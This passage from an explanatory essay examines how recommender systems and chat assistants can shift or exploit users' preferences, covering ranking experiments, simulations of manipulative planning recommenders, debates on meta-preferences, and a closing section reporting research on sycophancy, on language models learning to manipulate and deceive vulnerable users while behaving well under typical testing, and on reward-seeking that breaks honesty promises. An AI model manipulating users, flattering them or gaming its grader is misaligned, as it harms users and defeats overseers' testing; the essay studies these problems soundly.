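To use the question in ranking, they trained a model to predict any user's answer for any video. The ranking raised a video's score if the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 0.76, and lowered it if below 0.38. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36%, and use of the "not interested" option fell by 2.6%. The gain in sessions was probably so small partly because the ranking had to rely on predicted answers, whereas the 83% came from real ones.

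The study is evidence that a survey can both improve retention and reduce complaints, at least for two weeks. It is weaker evidence that the platform gave users more of what they value. The successful question asks people to predict the behaviour the company wants, and someone who cannot stop watching could truthfully answer "very likely". Asking whether a video was worth their time seems closer to what matters to users, but the answers did not help predict whether they would return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish any longer-term benefit to users.

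### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Both kinds of measure concern the individual user, but a feed can also affect how people treat one another. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether different rankings could reduce affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Thorburn is among the co-authors. They recruited 9,386 American adults, whose browsers ran an extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment lasted six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, though some of the algorithms only started in October. Each person was randomly assigned to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

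- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- *Diverse Approval*, which Thorburn helped to build, replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to find valuable.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
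- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied political leanings.

Taken together, the algorithms reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades. *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations, and were the only two with statistically significant individual effects.

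Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise suggests that X's own ranking was not maximizing the time these users spent there, and that a platform can make its feed less divisive without necessarily losing its audience. The researchers do not know why X differed from the other two.

Users' reported experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The measure combines questions about whether people made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, came across something that affected them negatively, or saw content they thought was bad for the world. The experiment found no effect on well-being.

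Social benefit therefore conflicted slightly with what users wanted, because the feeds that improved people's feelings about their opponents also left them less pleased with what they saw. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team offers two explanations. They had little chance to test the algorithms on users beforehand, and news about the other party may be unpleasant to read. Better design could solve the first problem but not the second. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* accounted for most of the decline in experience, while *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation without a significant decline. This is some evidence that the conflict is avoidable, although the experiment was too small to reliably distinguish the algorithms' effects on polarisation.

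The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also could not show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and gave politicians and journalists a reason to post differently. Stray and colleagues expect the effect on polarisation to be larger in that case.

None of the five algorithms ranked posts by what users said they wanted, so the experiment did not test whether asking them would help. The simulated timeline in the Twitter audit suggests that a feed built from users' own answers might have pleased them more but done less to reduce polarisation.

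## When recommendations change what people want

Users' tastes change, partly because of what they see, but a platform that ranks by clicks or survey answers treats those tastes as already there to be discovered. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the recommendations help to cause. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues worry about shifts that raise engagement while harming something else of value. They associate these shifts with manipulation, by which they mean an unwanted change in someone's attitudes or behaviour, even if nobody intended it.

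A single click can start to change what someone wants. For example, someone watches a video about running, and the recommender shows them more running videos and less of everything else. They become more interested in running and click on more of the videos, so the recommender shows them even more. People who worry about filter bubbles and echo chambers usually have this feedback loop in mind, but with political content.

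### Planning ahead

Most recommenders in use choose each slate based only on how the user will respond to it, not on how it might affect the user later. But companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a longer period. Such a system can recommend items that get a weak response today if they lead to stronger responses next week.

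Suppose a platform shows a user one of two topics in each of ten rounds. The numbers here are invented. Topic A always produces 0.5 units of engagement. Topic B produces 0.4 at first and 0.1 more each time the user sees it, up to 0.8, because the user comes to like it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Rounds 5 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 5.0 |
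| Always show B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 each | 7.0 |

A short-sighted system shows A every time, because 0.5 is higher than 0.4, and scores 5.0 in total. A planning system shows B instead. It is behind after two rounds, level after three and ahead from the fourth, and it finishes with 7.0. It gains the extra 2.0 by changing the user's taste, although its designers never told it to do that. Its total would be the same whether B was chess or conspiracy theories.

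Short-sighted systems can shift preferences too. If B earned 0.6 at first, a short-sighted system would also show B from the start, and the user's taste for it would grow just as much. But only the planning system will give up some immediate reward to bring the shift about. That ability can also help users. Stray and colleagues give the example of teaching, where a planning system could order lessons to suit the student, even if the early ones are less fun.

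Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks a recommender system that maximises clicks gains by making its users more predictable. A platform will often guess wrong about someone who might want either cooking or politics on a given evening, but it can guess right every time if they come to want only politics. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are the most predictable of all. As Computing's *Social media* reports, he said in the BBC's Reith Lectures that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward. The general argument is sound if a system can plan far enough ahead and people's tastes are malleable enough. The claim about extremists needs separate evidence, since a devoted fan of cricket or baking may be just as easy to predict.

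### A simulated population

Russell later helped test the argument in a simulation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used simulated users because researchers cannot directly observe real users' preferences. They represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle. The closer an item's direction was to the user's, the more the user valued it. All the users started near 130 degrees and gradually moved towards preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. In some parts of the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

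The short-sighted recommender pulled users towards one region of the circle, and the planning recommender pulled them there much more strongly. Carroll and colleagues then asked how much users would have valued the same items if their preferences had not shifted in this way. They judged the items by the preferences users started with, and by the preferences users would have developed if they had received random recommendations. They call the shifts under random recommendations "natural".

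| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system looks best to a company that measures only engagement, but users would have found its choices worthless before their preferences changed. The last row shows the remedy that Carroll and colleagues propose, a system that maximises the sum of all three columns instead of current engagement alone. This penalises the system for moving people away from either standard. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30% compared with the ordinary planning system and about 8% compared with the short-sighted one.

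A real platform could not observe its users' preferences directly, as the researchers could. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict how preferences would change, using only the records of slates and choices that a platform would have. A penalised recommender trained with these predictions did nearly as well, scoring 5.61 when judged by users' initial preferences.

The simulation shows that the incentive can lead to manipulation and that a penalty can counteract it. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which a planning system would manipulate its users. The penalised system was also trained to maximise the measures it did well on, so those results are unsurprising.

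### Evidence from real platforms

Stray and colleagues cite six simulations, built in different ways, in which recommenders polarised people's preferences. They take the shared result as a sign that the effect could be robust. But every such simulation relies on an assumed rule for how tastes respond to recommendations, so all six could produce the same result even if real people respond differently.

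The evidence from platforms was mixed when Stray and colleagues reviewed it. One study tracked people who watched far-right videos on YouTube between 2016 and 2019, and found that their viewing matched broader patterns across the web, including on sites with no recommender. An experiment on Twitter found that the platform's algorithm reduced the amount of more extreme political material people saw. Other researchers programmed bots to click on certain topics and found that the bots were then shown more of the same. This confirms the half of the feedback loop in which recommenders respond to what users click. Because bots have no preferences, these studies could not test the other half, in which recommendations change what people want.

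Newer experiments give better evidence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from summer 2023 that randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their policy priorities and their views of current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. They were also more likely to follow at least one conservative account (11.7%, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed). Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the parties.

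Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the algorithm leading users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This may be why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes. Another possible reason is that the minority who had chosen a chronological feed differ from other users. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues found that six months of altered feeds slightly changed how people felt about the two parties, but they found no effect on empathy for political opponents or support for partisan violence.

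These experiments show that feeds can change some attitudes and that the change can outlast the feed. They are weaker evidence that feeds change what people want to see. Someone who follows a new account may have acquired a new taste or found something they would have liked all along.

A sleep campaign shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users selected for the campaign, and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

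Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, and that it learned from the hidden demand the campaign revealed. Their analysis of what users saw afterwards supports the view that the recommender changed, but it is harder to rule out that users changed as well. In the two-topic example, the platform's log would show engagement with B rising from 0.4 to 0.8 whether the user was acquiring a taste for B or discovering one they already had.

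### When is a shift wrong?

Even perfect evidence that a recommender changed someone's tastes would not show that it did anything wrong. People take courses in wine or jazz partly to learn to like things they don't like yet. The penalty proposed by Carroll and colleagues would discourage a recommender from helping people do this, since random recommendations would rarely teach anyone to enjoy jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback because they want to flag every shift they have no particular reason to trust.

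Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that this ignores what users think about the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. A person with a guilty pleasure enjoys something but wishes they didn't. People can also wish they liked something they don't. Ashton or Franklin, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and would presumably welcome a recommender that brought this about. They argue that a platform can tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only by knowing the user's meta-preferences, however well it understands what caused the shifts.

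People also care about how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin think a person can know exactly how someone is manipulating them and still be manipulated, so being open with users is not enough without their permission. They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user and ask before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals could say whether this was a real taste or an anomaly. Predicting an item's effects would be hard, because researchers still struggle to measure how recommendations affect people even afterwards.

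Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first. It might persuade someone that there is nothing wrong with watching videos all night, then get their sincere permission to recommend more. They reply that meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. This stability offers some protection, but they don't know how much, and a platform may have years to influence a user.

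In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask the general question of whose judgement should count when a person's judgement can change. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw them he would come to believe them and want more. Showing him one is worth −100 by his current judgement and +100 once he believes them. If a system shows him one each round and adds up how he feels at each moment, its total is −100 after the first round, zero after the second and positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts, all of which have flaws. The table gives simplified versions of five.

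| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | The system converts him, since his later approval outweighs his early dislike |
| Bob at the end | The system converts him, even if there is only one round |
| Bob at the start | If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | The system cannot help him improve on that |
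| Every Bob the system could produce | The system can do nothing |

The last rule permits a policy only if each possible version of the user would judge it at least as good as having no system. In symbols, EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every state of mind θ the user could reach, where EU_θ is expected value as judged in that state. This is the safest of the five rules, but it makes the system useless whenever those versions disagree as sharply as Bob's do.

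Most readers will think Bob's original judgement deserves more weight. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, we can't use the mathematics to explain why, because the same numbers also fit cases where the influence seems good. For example, Bob might hate exercise until he takes it up.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which cites the essay by Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, argues that this is a fault of preferences in general. A ranking of options looks the same whether it reflects a person's values, an addiction, a fad or pressure from friends. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or afraid of disappointing their parents. Economists and philosophers have proposed ways to correct preferences, such as ignoring choices made under addiction, adjusting for missing information or consulting meta-preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply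 that somebody must first decide what counts as an addiction or enough information, and cannot base that decision on preferences. Franklin, who had argued for meta-preferences three years earlier, is a co-author of the paper.

This criticism is stronger than the worry that meta-preferences can be shaped, because it would apply even if meta-preferences never changed. A person may endorse their own compulsion, and calling that a mistake requires a view of what is good for people that doesn't come from their preferences. Asking people questions also requires such a view, because a platform can only ask a few and needs some idea of what matters to choose them.

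Edelman and colleagues want to replace preferences with what they call thick models of value, which would represent why a person cares about something and how it fits with their other values. For example, someone might value honesty because it makes trust possible. Such a model might distinguish a change of mind caused by reflection from one caused by endless scrolling. But they admit that the approach is mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also raises the question of who decides what counts as a value, whereas a platform that relies on meta-preferences can at least say that the standard came from the user.

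### Chat assistants trained on approval

Other researchers have raised the same problem about chat assistants, which companies train partly on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this training to letting Bob at the end decide, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information, as well as by giving a better answer.

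OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

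The episode is good evidence that users' approval can be a poor proxy for what serves them, but it does not show that anyone's preferences shifted. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, as they tire of clickbait. But if they come to depend on it, they will report satisfaction for as long as the flattery continues, and a system that optimizes over a longer period can gain more from making them dependent.

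Averages can also hide the harm when it falls on only a few users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that tested such a model on typical users might find nothing wrong.

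A model may also learn to pursue approval itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. Others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's beliefs about the grader therefore affected its behavior much more later in training.

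When a model's grader is a person, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, one way for the model to win approval is to change what that person likes. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a model would try to do this.
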